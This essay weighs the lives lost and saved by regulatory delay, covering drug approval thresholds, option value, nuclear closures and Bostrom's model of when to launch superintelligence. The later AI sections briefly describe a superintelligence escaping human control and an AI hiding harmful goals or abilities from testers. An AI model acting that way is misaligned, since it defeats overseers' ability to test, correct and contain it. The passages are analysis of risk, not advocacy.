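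Unleash Prosperity has also presented the result as hundreds of millions of years of life, and credits the study with helping to launch an FDA policy to speed up approvals. At $100,000 per year of life, the low end of the range, $10 trillion for a single year, comes to 100 million years of life, or about three and a half months for every American. US life expectancy has risen by about three months a year since 1900 from all causes, including clean water and safer childbirth. The low end would therefore be a generous value for one year of all progress in health, unless it also includes large gains to people not yet born.

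### Ranking the evidence

The cases with the best evidence mostly involve short delays that came after a trial had shown how many deaths a product prevented. The largest death totals depend on longer chains of assumptions. The table lists the cases with the strongest evidence first.

| Rank | Case | Estimate | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early approval of cancer drugs | 76,000 life-years gained | Trials measured survival, and the total includes failures |
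| 2 | Timolol, seven months in 1981 | At most 4,000–5,800 deaths | A randomised trial counted deaths, and the dates are clear |
| 3 | RTS,S, 2015–21 | 7,000–40,000 deaths | Randomised pilots measured deaths |
| 4 | COVID-19 vaccines, three weeks | Thousands of deaths, perhaps low tens of thousands | Good trials and exact dates, but a modelled roll-out |
| 5 | Reactors closed in Germany | Roughly 300–1,100 deaths a year | Hourly power records, with modelled pollution deaths |
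| 6 | Reactors closed in Japan | Roughly 2,300–4,500 deaths from higher prices | City death records, extrapolated to the country |
| 7 | Cancer drugs never developed | 70,000–1.7 million life-years per year's patients | A comparison between types of cancer |
| 8 | Faster review under user fees | 60,000–310,000 life-years gained, before subtracting harm | Real approval dates, with benefits inferred from sales |
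| 9 | Gieringer's count for all drugs | 21,000–120,000 deaths a decade | Death rates and expert opinion |
| 10 | 1962 drug amendments | No count of deaths | A real fall in new drugs, with disputed causes |
| 11 | Reactors never built | 318 million life-years, almost certainly too high | An extended trend |

HIV combination therapy is not in the table because its benefit is well established but the year of regulatory delay is hypothetical. The claim of 102 million deaths and the $10 trillion estimate would both come below the last row.

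The order of the middle rows is debatable. User fees rank low, even though they have better records than most of the cases above them, because a plausible figure for Vioxx can turn the gain into a loss. No single correction would reverse the German result, because burning more coal certainly kills people and only the number is in doubt. Peltzman's study ranks near the bottom as a source of death counts, but it would rank considerably higher as evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs.

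## When waiting is worth its cost

Even an accurate count of the people who died during a delay measures only the harm from waiting. The delay was still worthwhile if what people learned in that time prevented more harm than the delay caused. Regulators must judge this before they know whether a product works, so they need a way to decide how much evidence is enough and how long to spend getting it.

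### How sure a regulator should be

Luck can make a useless drug look good in a trial. The FDA normally limits this risk to 2.5 per cent, so a drug that does nothing should pass no more than one trial in 40. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked whether the limit should be the same for every disease. They calculated that it should be 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly on average.

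They used Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns a probability to each possible truth and a cost to each mistake, then finds the trial design with the lowest expected harm:

Expected harm = chance the drug is useless × (harm to trial patients + chance it passes × harm of wrongful approval) + chance the drug works × (harm from the time the trial takes + chance it fails × harm of wrongful rejection)

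An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), assumes that a new drug has a 50 per cent chance of working. It uses American data on death and disability to score the severity of each disease from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), with pancreatic cancer at 0.71 and prostate cancer at 0.05. It scores the side effects of a useless drug at 0.07, the average for harm from medical treatment. Wrongly rejecting a pancreatic cancer drug therefore counts as about ten times as bad as wrongly approving one, while wrongly rejecting a prostate cancer drug counts as slightly less bad than wrongly approving one.

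The table applies their 2015 figures to 100 pancreatic cancer drugs, half of which work. The usual design in the table has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works.

| | Usual design | Design with the least expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a useless drug passes | 2.5% | 27.9% |
| Patients in each half of the trial | 1,345 | 1,027 |
| Useless drugs approved, out of 50 | 1 | 14 |
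| Effective drugs rejected, out of 50 | 5 | 1 |

Patients get 13 more useless drugs and 4 more that work. If missing a drug that works is ten times as bad as taking a useless one, the benefit outweighs the harm.

Montazerhodjat and Lo reject any general claim that the FDA is too conservative. They examined 25 leading causes of death and found that the agency's threshold was too strict for 20 and too loose for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer and account for about three-quarters of all the cases. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) nevertheless cites their work to support the claim that the agency is "far too conservative" and is filling an invisible graveyard.

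The weakest part of the calculation is the harm of rejecting a good drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo set it equal to the whole burden of the disease, as though any drug that worked would remove all of it. Cancer drugs seldom come close. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Should we accept higher p values than 0.05 for new cancer drugs?*, cite a review of 71 approvals for solid tumours in which the median gain in survival was 2.1 months. If an effective drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the same formulas would give a threshold of about 4 per cent, not far from the FDA's. (Another assumption errs in the opposite direction, because Montazerhodjat and Lo suppose that every useless drug also has side effects.)

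The result is also very sensitive to the assumed chance that the drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that increasing this chance from 50 to 60 per cent would raise the threshold for pancreatic cancer to 51.2 per cent, so a useless drug would pass more often than not. Reducing the chance to 20 per cent would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. Experts who disagree about a drug's prospects could therefore disagree widely about how much evidence to require.

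Kemp and Prasad, responding to a version of the analysis for cancer drugs, feared that looser thresholds would let many drugs that don't work onto the market. They argued that the true risk of approving an ineffective drug is already well above 2.5 per cent. The FDA approves a third of cancer drugs on studies with no comparison group and two-thirds on surrogate endpoints, and trial patients tend to be younger and healthier than the people who later take the drug. This is a good reason not to take the formula's output literally, since the formula assumes an unbiased trial that measures what matters, but it is a weaker argument for keeping the same threshold for every disease.

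The FDA is considering a limited version of this idea. Its draft guidance from January, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), keeps the 2.5 per cent threshold as the default for ordinary trials. For some Bayesian trials, however, it would let companies propose a standard that weighs the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of not approving an effective one.

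A month later the FDA loosened its standards regardless of how deadly the disease is. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that companies would normally need one major trial instead of two. Prasad, who had opposed looser thresholds in 2017, was by then a senior official at the agency. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold, but a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. But if each trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a good drug, a two-trial requirement rejects 19 good drugs in 100, while a one-trial requirement rejects 10.

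Prasad and Makary argued that other evidence, such as a drug's effects on biological measurements, now provides much of the confirmation that a second trial would, according to BioSpace's *It's Official*. The FDA had already been able to approve drugs on one trial plus supporting evidence since 1997. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the single-trial policy.

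### Choices that nobody can undo

Isakov and colleagues' model has one decision, at the end of one trial. Many real decisions can be postponed, and people may know more later. Arrow and Fisher studied this problem for wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A planner who preserves a valley can still develop it later, but one who develops it cannot get the wild valley back.

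Suppose a dam would bring in $10 million over the next decade and $100 million after that. If the valley is left wild, it will be worth nothing for the next decade and then either $20 million or $160 million, with equal probability, depending on how much people come to value wilderness. The wild valley's average value is $90 million, less than the dam's $110 million, so a planner who looks only at averages builds the dam now.

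But a planner who waits ten years will know what the valley is worth. If it is worth $20 million, the planner builds the dam and gets $100 million. If it is worth $160 million, the planner leaves the valley alone and keeps that value. Waiting is therefore worth $130 million on average, so building the dam now is a mistake.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the general result. If D is the later value of development and P the later value of preservation, then for a planner who has kept both options open, learning is worth

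E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what the planner gets by choosing after learning, and the second is what the planner gets by choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information. In the example it is $130 million minus $100 million, or $30 million.

That is the value of information, which Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes from the net gain from waiting. Here the planner gives up the dam's first $10 million to learn, so waiting is better than building now by only $20 million.

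The OECD points out that this extra value requires all three of uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the planner would learn nothing more in ten years, waiting would only delay the dam's income. If removing the dam cost nothing and fully restored the valley, the planner could build now, collect the $10 million and still decide later whether to keep the dam.

Death is irreversible whether a drug causes it or a patient dies waiting for one, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify always waiting when lives are at stake. Arrow and Fisher's argument concerns which decision leaves more choices open. Regulators can approve a delayed drug later and can usually withdraw an approved one, so the argument gives only limited support to delaying an ordinary drug. It is stronger when approval would make learning about the drug harder, for instance because patients who can buy it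 refuse to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

### Trying out the choices on one treatment

Suppose a new treatment has a 70 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives a year and a 30 per cent chance of causing 15,000 deaths a year. A better treatment will replace it in ten years. A two-year trial would show for certain whether it saves lives or causes deaths.

If the regulator approves the treatment now and nobody ever learns whether it helps or harms, the average result is 7,000 lives saved and 4,500 lost each year, a net 25,000 saved over the decade. If the regulator waits two years for the trial, the treatment saves nobody in that time, but patients use it for the remaining eight years only if it works. That saves an average of 56,000 lives. If the regulator approves the treatment now, learns from its use, and withdraws it after two years if it proves harmful, the average rises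 to 61,000, because a good treatment helps people for all ten years and a bad one kills for only two.

| Average lives saved over ten years | 70% chance that it works | 95% chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now and never learn | 25,000 | 87,500 |
| Wait two years for the trial | 56,000 | 76,000 |
| Approve now, withdraw after two years if harmful | 61,000 | 93,500 |

At a 95 per cent chance of success, approving without learning anything beats waiting for the trial. The two are equal at about 88 per cent. The length of the trial matters too. At 70 per cent, even a six-year trial would be better than never learning, but at 95 per cent a trial would have to finish within about nine months. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used a model of the same general kind to ask when to launch advanced AI.)

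An average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome is. Approving now and withdrawing later saves 5,000 more lives on average than waiting, but it has a 30 per cent chance of killing 30,000 people. Someone could reasonably prefer to wait, particularly if a disaster that large would make people refuse other treatments.

Whether to wait depends mainly on how much people would learn by waiting, whether they would learn as much by using the treatment, and whether they could stop any harm they found.

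Waiting saves more lives than immediate approval only if it produces information. If the regulator left the application in a queue for two years and then approved the treatment without a trial, it would save 20,000 lives at the 70 per cent odds, 5,000 fewer than if it had approved the treatment at once. A trial that sometimes gives the wrong answer saves fewer lives than a perfect one, but with the FDA's usual threshold and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a good treatment, waiting for the trial would still save about 49,500.

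Whether people would learn as much from use is harder to judge. Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts (2016), in *The Proper Role of the FDA for the 21st Century*, argue that doctors can learn more about survival after a drug goes on sale than from trials beforehand, because they see many more kinds of patient. That is true for some purposes, and it would favour early approval. But ordinary use did not reveal the danger of the heart drugs tested in CAST. In the example, approving now is better than waiting only if use has at least an 86 per cent chance of exposing a harmful treatment within two years. (This assumes that a treatment not exposed by then stays on sale for the whole decade.)

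The regulator could also release the treatment to a random half of patients and compare them with the rest. After two years it would give the treatment to everyone or to nobody. This saves 58,500 lives on average, more than withholding it from everyone during the trial, and it provides the comparison group that ordinary use lacks. The malaria pilots worked in much this way. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some conclusions about waiting change when a planner can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it.

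Stopping the harm takes time even after someone discovers it. In the example, approving now is better than waiting only if a harmful treatment is taken off sale within about three years. Tibau and colleagues found that cancer approvals that ended in withdrawal had lasted a median of 3.8 years, although the usual problem with those drugs was a lack of proven benefit, not a raised death rate. A regulator could probably act faster against a drug that was clearly killing people. But if nobody could withdraw the treatment, approving it now would save 25,000 lives on average, however quickly doctors discovered the harm, and waiting for the trial would save more than twice as many.

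## The claim that delaying advanced AI costs lives

The argument over slow drug approval reached American AI policy on 6 May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying a possible executive order on new AI models. He said companies should release them only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026; Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). The immediate cause was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the general public because it could find and exploit software flaws. An order would probably have applied to Mythos first, according to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*.

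### The FDA as a model and as a warning

Critics answered Hassett with the drug cases. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites beta-blockers and the 1988 AIDS protest, and attributes the "invisible graveyard" to officials being blamed only for bad approvals. It argues that requiring approval would do even more harm in AI. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and superseded within 10 to 15 months, and one model has many uses, so delaying it could hold back the whole economy. The essay adds that big companies can afford lawyers and delays that start-ups cannot, and that requiring a licence for software that produces speech may be unconstitutional.

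The essay's history is selective. Only the last seven months of the beta-blocker delay came after clear evidence that timolol saved heart-attack survivors, and the protesters of 1988 wanted faster approval but still wanted proof that a drug works. The essay also lists things AI can do, such as reading scans and matching patients to trials, but gives no estimate of how many lives any of them saves. Older models stay on sale while a new one is delayed, so people miss only the new model's improvements over them.

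In 2024 the AI Now Institute had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same history, crediting the FDA's rules with making companies research their drugs. DES and the heart drugs in CAST support this reading. If it is right, AI companies that can sell their models without such research will do less of it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether reviewing AI models would produce similar knowledge or only delay their release.

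The Trump administration never set up an FDA-style review of AI models. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked draft order under which companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for 90 days before launch. The draft ruled out mandatory licences, but President Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order "could have been a blocker". On 2 June he signed an order (AM 920 The Answer, *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, 2026) that his adviser David Sacks said "expressly forbids" a new licensing system (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). The research director of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance praised Trump for rejecting an approval process, saying it would have held back AI just as the FDA holds back medicines (*Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order*).

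Görgen objects to the comparison from the opposite side. The FDA is a civilian agency that publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court, whereas the draft gave the testing to the National Security Agency, which would have done it in secret. The draft also did not require companies to prove anything, so Hassett's comparison fitted the policy poorly.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

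Critics of an "FDA for AI" mostly had better software in mind. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a much larger claim about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost everything. He has warned for decades that such a system might kill everyone, and he still thinks so. But about 170,000 people die every day, and he believes that a superintelligence under human control could cure disease and reverse ageing. He replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

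His simplest model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, and stays there. Someone with that risk lives another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

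(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent

If success adds only 20 years, people have 60 years left instead of 40, and the condition becomes

(1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent

He also considers that life after a successful launch could be better as well as longer. If it is twice as good, each of the 60 years counts double, and the limit rises from 33 to 67 per cent.

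These limits are high because the model gives equal weight to every year of life, whether it is the next or the thousandth. Suppose a successful launch had only a 1 per cent chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise changed nothing. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 53.6, and a 25 per cent risk of killing everyone would be acceptable under the model. Bostrom remarks that few people would toss a coin that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

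He therefore also tries discounting, counting each future year a little less than the one before. At his middle rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy count as about 33, and 40 years as about 18. The limit then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent, or to 72 per cent if the later years are twice as good. So the 97 per cent figure depends at least as much on how people value distant years as on what medicine might achieve.

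### How long to wait

A real decision-maker could also launch later, when the system might be safer. In Bostrom's waiting model, each year until the launch, one in 40 people dies and safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction.

If launching an advanced AI had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and research lowered that risk by a tenth each year, waiting a year would raise the chance of surviving the launch to 55 per cent. About 2.5 per cent of people die during a year, so each person would have a 53.6 per cent chance of living through both the wait and the launch, which is better than the 50 per cent chance from launching at once. If research lowered the risk by only a hundredth each year, the chance after a year's wait would be 49.3 per cent, and launching at once would be better. If research removed nine-tenths of the risk each year, two years would bring it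 down to 0.5 per cent, and a third year would lose more people to ordinary deaths than it saved.

Long waits therefore make sense only when research is quick enough to be worth waiting for and too slow to finish the job soon. The exact rule is to keep waiting while

r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p)

Here p is the current risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which it is falling, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ is the yearly death rate afterwards (1/1,400). The left side is the gain from waiting a little longer, mostly the fall in risk. The right side is the chance of dying before the launch, which matters only if the launch would have gone well. Solving for p gives the risk at which to stop waiting, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The waiting times in the table are Bostrom's, and the second column is calculated from his formula.

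| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The second column shows the chance that the AI kills everyone if it is launched at the model's optimal time. When safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, that chance is nearly one in five.

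Part of that tolerance for risk comes from the model's simplifying assumption that one person in 40 dies each year. This constant rate gives the right life expectancy, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The true rate is about 0.75 per cent a year, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. The model therefore makes short waits look about three times as deadly as they are. With the real death rate, and research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the highest risk at which launching is better than waiting falls from 19 per cent to 6 or 7 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is then roughly ten years instead of eight months.

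### Quickly to the capability, slowly to the launch

Bostrom doubts that safety research would progress at a steady pace. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it in confinement and use its abilities to help them. He expects a burst of progress then, followed by diminishing returns as they run out of easy problems.

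In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three and a half months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. The risk roughly halves in the first 1.3 years, but over the next five it falls by less than a quarter of what is left, while people go on dying. The best pause in this example is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent.

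If the useful research can happen only at the end, there is little reason to go slowly before then. Suppose the capability is ten years away, the starting risk is 20 per cent, and research before then lowers that risk by just 5 per cent a year. In the model, the best policy is to reach the capability as fast as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on the burst of progress, which he has good reasons to expect but no data on. A developer that hurried to the capability and then found its researchers stuck would have given up years of preparation without the benefit it expected. Rivals close behind might also leave it no time to pause.

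He then supposes that researchers can test the system as they work, launching early if the tests keep going well and late if they don't. The benefit of testing is again the value of information, and he adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. Governments might impose it too early, find that it achieved nothing, and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so progress could be dangerously abrupt afterwards. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is more comfortable with a leading company using its head start to pause, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, though he notes that any lead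 is currently a matter of months.

### Who and what the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the decision to count only people alive today. Bostrom had earlier stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. If those future people count, extinction is far worse than eight billion deaths, and even a very long delay could be justified if it slightly reduced that risk.

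Bostrom agrees that the paper leaves this out. Replying to similar criticism under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not defend the narrow view as correct, but that it may be part of a better view and is worth working out separately. Häggström regards the restriction as a "deniability clause" and fears that policymakers will take the conclusion literally. His worry is fair, because the paper's slogan is much easier to remember than its assumptions.

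A small concern for future people makes the best wait much longer. One forum reader reran the waiting model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 per cent starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19.

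Forum participants disagreed about whether real people have such concerns. One critic cited climate policy and rules for storing nuclear waste over centuries as evidence that they do. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on these than on the comfort of current citizens. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. This evidence doesn't show that people are indifferent to extinction, and even a mild preference for avoiding it is enough to lengthen the wait by years.

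The model also assumes the medical benefits. Bostrom points out that AI short of superintelligence would be unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients around the world. In the model, however, a successful superintelligence lowers everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old on the day it is launched. A ten-year lag would barely change the 97 per cent limit, because ten years is short compared with 1,400. The assumption matters more if the treatments never come, or if they come without superintelligence.

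Bostrom examines the case in which ordinary medicine has already cut death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. The best pause in his main example, which starts from a 50 per cent risk, would then grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. Several readers complained that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is. He replied that research on ageing has been slow so far but that AI might speed it up, and he took that possibility as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible.

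People may also want things that a count of healthy years omits, such as for their children to grow up or for humanity to continue after them. Bostrom argues that family feeling roughly cancels out, because grandparents who would wait for the sake of the young have grandchildren who would hurry to help them. This argument covers relatives who are alive now, but not people's concern for what comes later. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. He offers no survey, but he is probably right that few would accept a 95 per cent risk.

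The model also treats death as the worst that can happen. Another forum reader feared that a few powerful people would control the AI and hold everyone else in permanent servitude, and thought this was becoming more probable. Bostrom's arithmetic has no place for an outcome worse than death, and including one would lower every limit on acceptable risk. (He notes a correction in the other direction, that an AI which escaped human control might not kill everybody.)

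Häggström's last complaint is about consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but a launch would put everyone on Earth at risk, including those who said no. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and proposes requiring a solid majority of the world's population instead. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. On the forum he said that an analysis can help people choose whoever ought to make the decision, and that the real process will probably not be very legitimate. The first point is true but does not answer Häggström's demand. A long delay would raise a similar problem, because people who are dying now have not agreed to wait. But they would die of causes that already exist, and a launch would expose everyone else to a new one.

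### The delays of 2026

AI companies did hold back some of their work in 2026, for weeks or months at a time.

| What the company delayed | When | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of a model in the class of Claude Mythos Preview | April to 9 June | About 2 months |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Announced 18 August | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
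| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | About a month |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). In June it announced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Axios reported a pause by OpenAI in August, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records the release of Astra's successor.

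It is unclear whether anyone has measured how many deaths these delays caused. A careless estimate would multiply 170,000 deaths a day by the length of an 11-day pause and attribute 1.9 million deaths to the pause. That assumes the pause delayed superintelligence by the full 11 days, that no other company would have reached it first, and that people would have stopped dying on the day it arrived.

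A serious estimate would have to identify what people could have done with the delayed model that they could not do with the models already on sale. It would also have to subtract any harm the delay prevented. Organisations with early access to Mythos had about two months to repair their software before models of that class became widely available. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. Nobody knows how many attacks or accidents these precautions prevented.

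Economists have begun to model the losses from slowing AI, but under hypothetical rules. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) weighs the benefits and harms of holding back models that anyone can download, and its formula takes the yearly loss from delay as an input. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a company that puts its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development plan up to a year late. Because its computing power keeps growing, the company can carry out the delayed plan with a smaller share of it and use the rest for safety.

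Gan measures the value of the services customers lose and does not convert that loss into lives. In his scenario, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, one version of the plan cuts the risk to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If research is as productive as his central case assumes, a 7.5-month delay meets the same safety limit and customers lose 4.1 per cent. The inputs are the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's waiting times also depend on that unknown number.

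## How far the evidence carries over to AI

Withholding an AI system that would help doctors save lives would lead to deaths, just as withholding a drug does. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that old and ill people lose most by waiting for a technology that might cure them, while young and healthy people can wait longer.

Officials could easily overlook people who would benefit from treatments that AI systems haven't found yet. Unlike AIDS patients in 1988, these people can't name the treatments they want. But AI policy may not share the FDA's supposed bias towards delay. The most visible losers from caution about AI are large companies with access to the White House, and President Trump has already called off one order on AI testing.

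The difference between waiting for a trial and waiting in a queue applies fully to AI. A rule that holds a model back for 90 days does some good only if somebody uses the time to find a danger or prepare for one. But useful tests are harder to design for AI than for drugs. A drug trial measures an agreed outcome such as survival. The AI Now Institute observes that makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test, and that a system can work in controlled conditions and fail outside them. So regulators would probably learn less from a year of testing an AI model than from a year-long drug trial.

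### Harm to other people, and harm that cannot be stopped

Most of a drug's harm falls on the people who take it, usually on the advice of a doctor who has a duty to act in their interest. Employers, police forces and banks often use AI on people who may not know about it and have no one with a similar duty to them. Nuclear power is a closer comparison in this respect, because a reactor accident can harm people who never used the reactor's electricity.

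Vioxx harmed patients for five years before Merck withdrew it. A company can similarly switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded, and nobody could recall a superintelligence that had escaped human control. As in the earlier example of an uncertain treatment, waiting for evidence is worth more when nobody can withdraw a harmful product. The drug cases therefore understate the value of delaying the release of an AI that nobody could recall, provided that people learn something during the delay.

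The possible harm is also much larger. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, more than the highest estimate of American deaths from Vioxx. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, while many others consider the danger remote. The history of drug regulation cannot settle that disagreement, because no drug has put the whole population at risk.

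Drug lag is measurable because countries approve drugs at different times, as Britain and the United States did with beta-blockers. If superintelligence transformed the whole world at once, there would be no early and late countries to compare, so nobody could find out afterwards how many lives an earlier launch would have saved. Ordinary AI products don't have this problem, because hospitals and countries will adopt them at different times and researchers can compare early users with late ones.

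The best counts of deaths from drug delays also rely on trials that had already measured the benefit, such as the Norwegian trial of timolol. For advanced AI, there are only forecasts of the benefit. Häggström describes one from the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, envisages a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. If Amodei is right, a year's delay could lead to more deaths than any drug delay on record. But an estimate of those deaths would be only as reliable as his forecast, and it would include no equivalent of the failed drugs in Naci and colleagues' count for cancer.

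### Releasing AI in stages

AI would resemble drugs more closely if it arrived gradually. Bostrom acknowledges that it may arrive through a series of advances and releases rather than a single launch, though he expects the main points of his analysis to hold anyway. A company could give each new model to a few users, watch what happened, and then widen access or withdraw it. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview. People would get some of the benefits early, and most mistakes would be small enough to correct.

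This reply is persuasive for most of the AI that companies sell now, but less so for much more capable systems. Each new model is a new product, and, as with drugs, the safety of earlier products is weak evidence that the next one is safe. Unlike a drug, an AI system may also be able to tell when it is being tested. Häggström warns that a superintelligence with harmful goals would probably understand its situation well enough to hide those goals, or its abilities, from testers. He adds that research, some of it by Anthropic, suggests that current systems are beginning to develop this kind of awareness. If so, a good record in early releases would be less reassuring than a good record in early drug trials.

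### How much AI has sped up medicine

In September 2026, supporters of rapid AI development argued that slowing the most advanced models would delay life-saving medicines. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) replied by citing a review in a leading scientific journal that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". According to the review, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a molecule that binds to a target in the body must also have many other properties to be a drug, and researchers have to get these right too.

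By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the agency is due to decide on in early 2027. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Psoriasis is rarely fatal, so approval would be little evidence that AI saves lives.

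AI-discovered drugs have done well in phase 1 human trials, which mainly test safety. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent passed, compared with 40 to 65 per cent of drugs historically. But only about 40 per cent passed phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, and this is close to the usual rate. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) mentions one failure, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS that never got beyond an early trial.

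The table shows why phase 2 matters so much. It uses the FDA's rough figures for all drugs, in which 70 per cent pass phase 1, 33 per cent pass phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent pass phase 3. For phase 3, the table uses the midpoint, 27.5 per cent.

| | Drugs entering phase 2 | Drugs entering phase 3 | Drugs passing phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates at the usual rates | 70 | 23 | 6 |
| 100 candidates, 90% pass phase 1 | 90 | 30 | 8 |
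| 100 candidates, 66% pass phase 2 | 70 | 46 | 13 |
| 200 candidates at the usual rates | 140 | 46 | 13 |

Making drugs safer in phase 1 adds only two successes. Finding twice as many candidates doubles the successes but also doubles the number of trials needed at every stage. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares this to seven lanes of traffic feeding into one slow toll booth, where a fast car gets through no sooner than a slow one.

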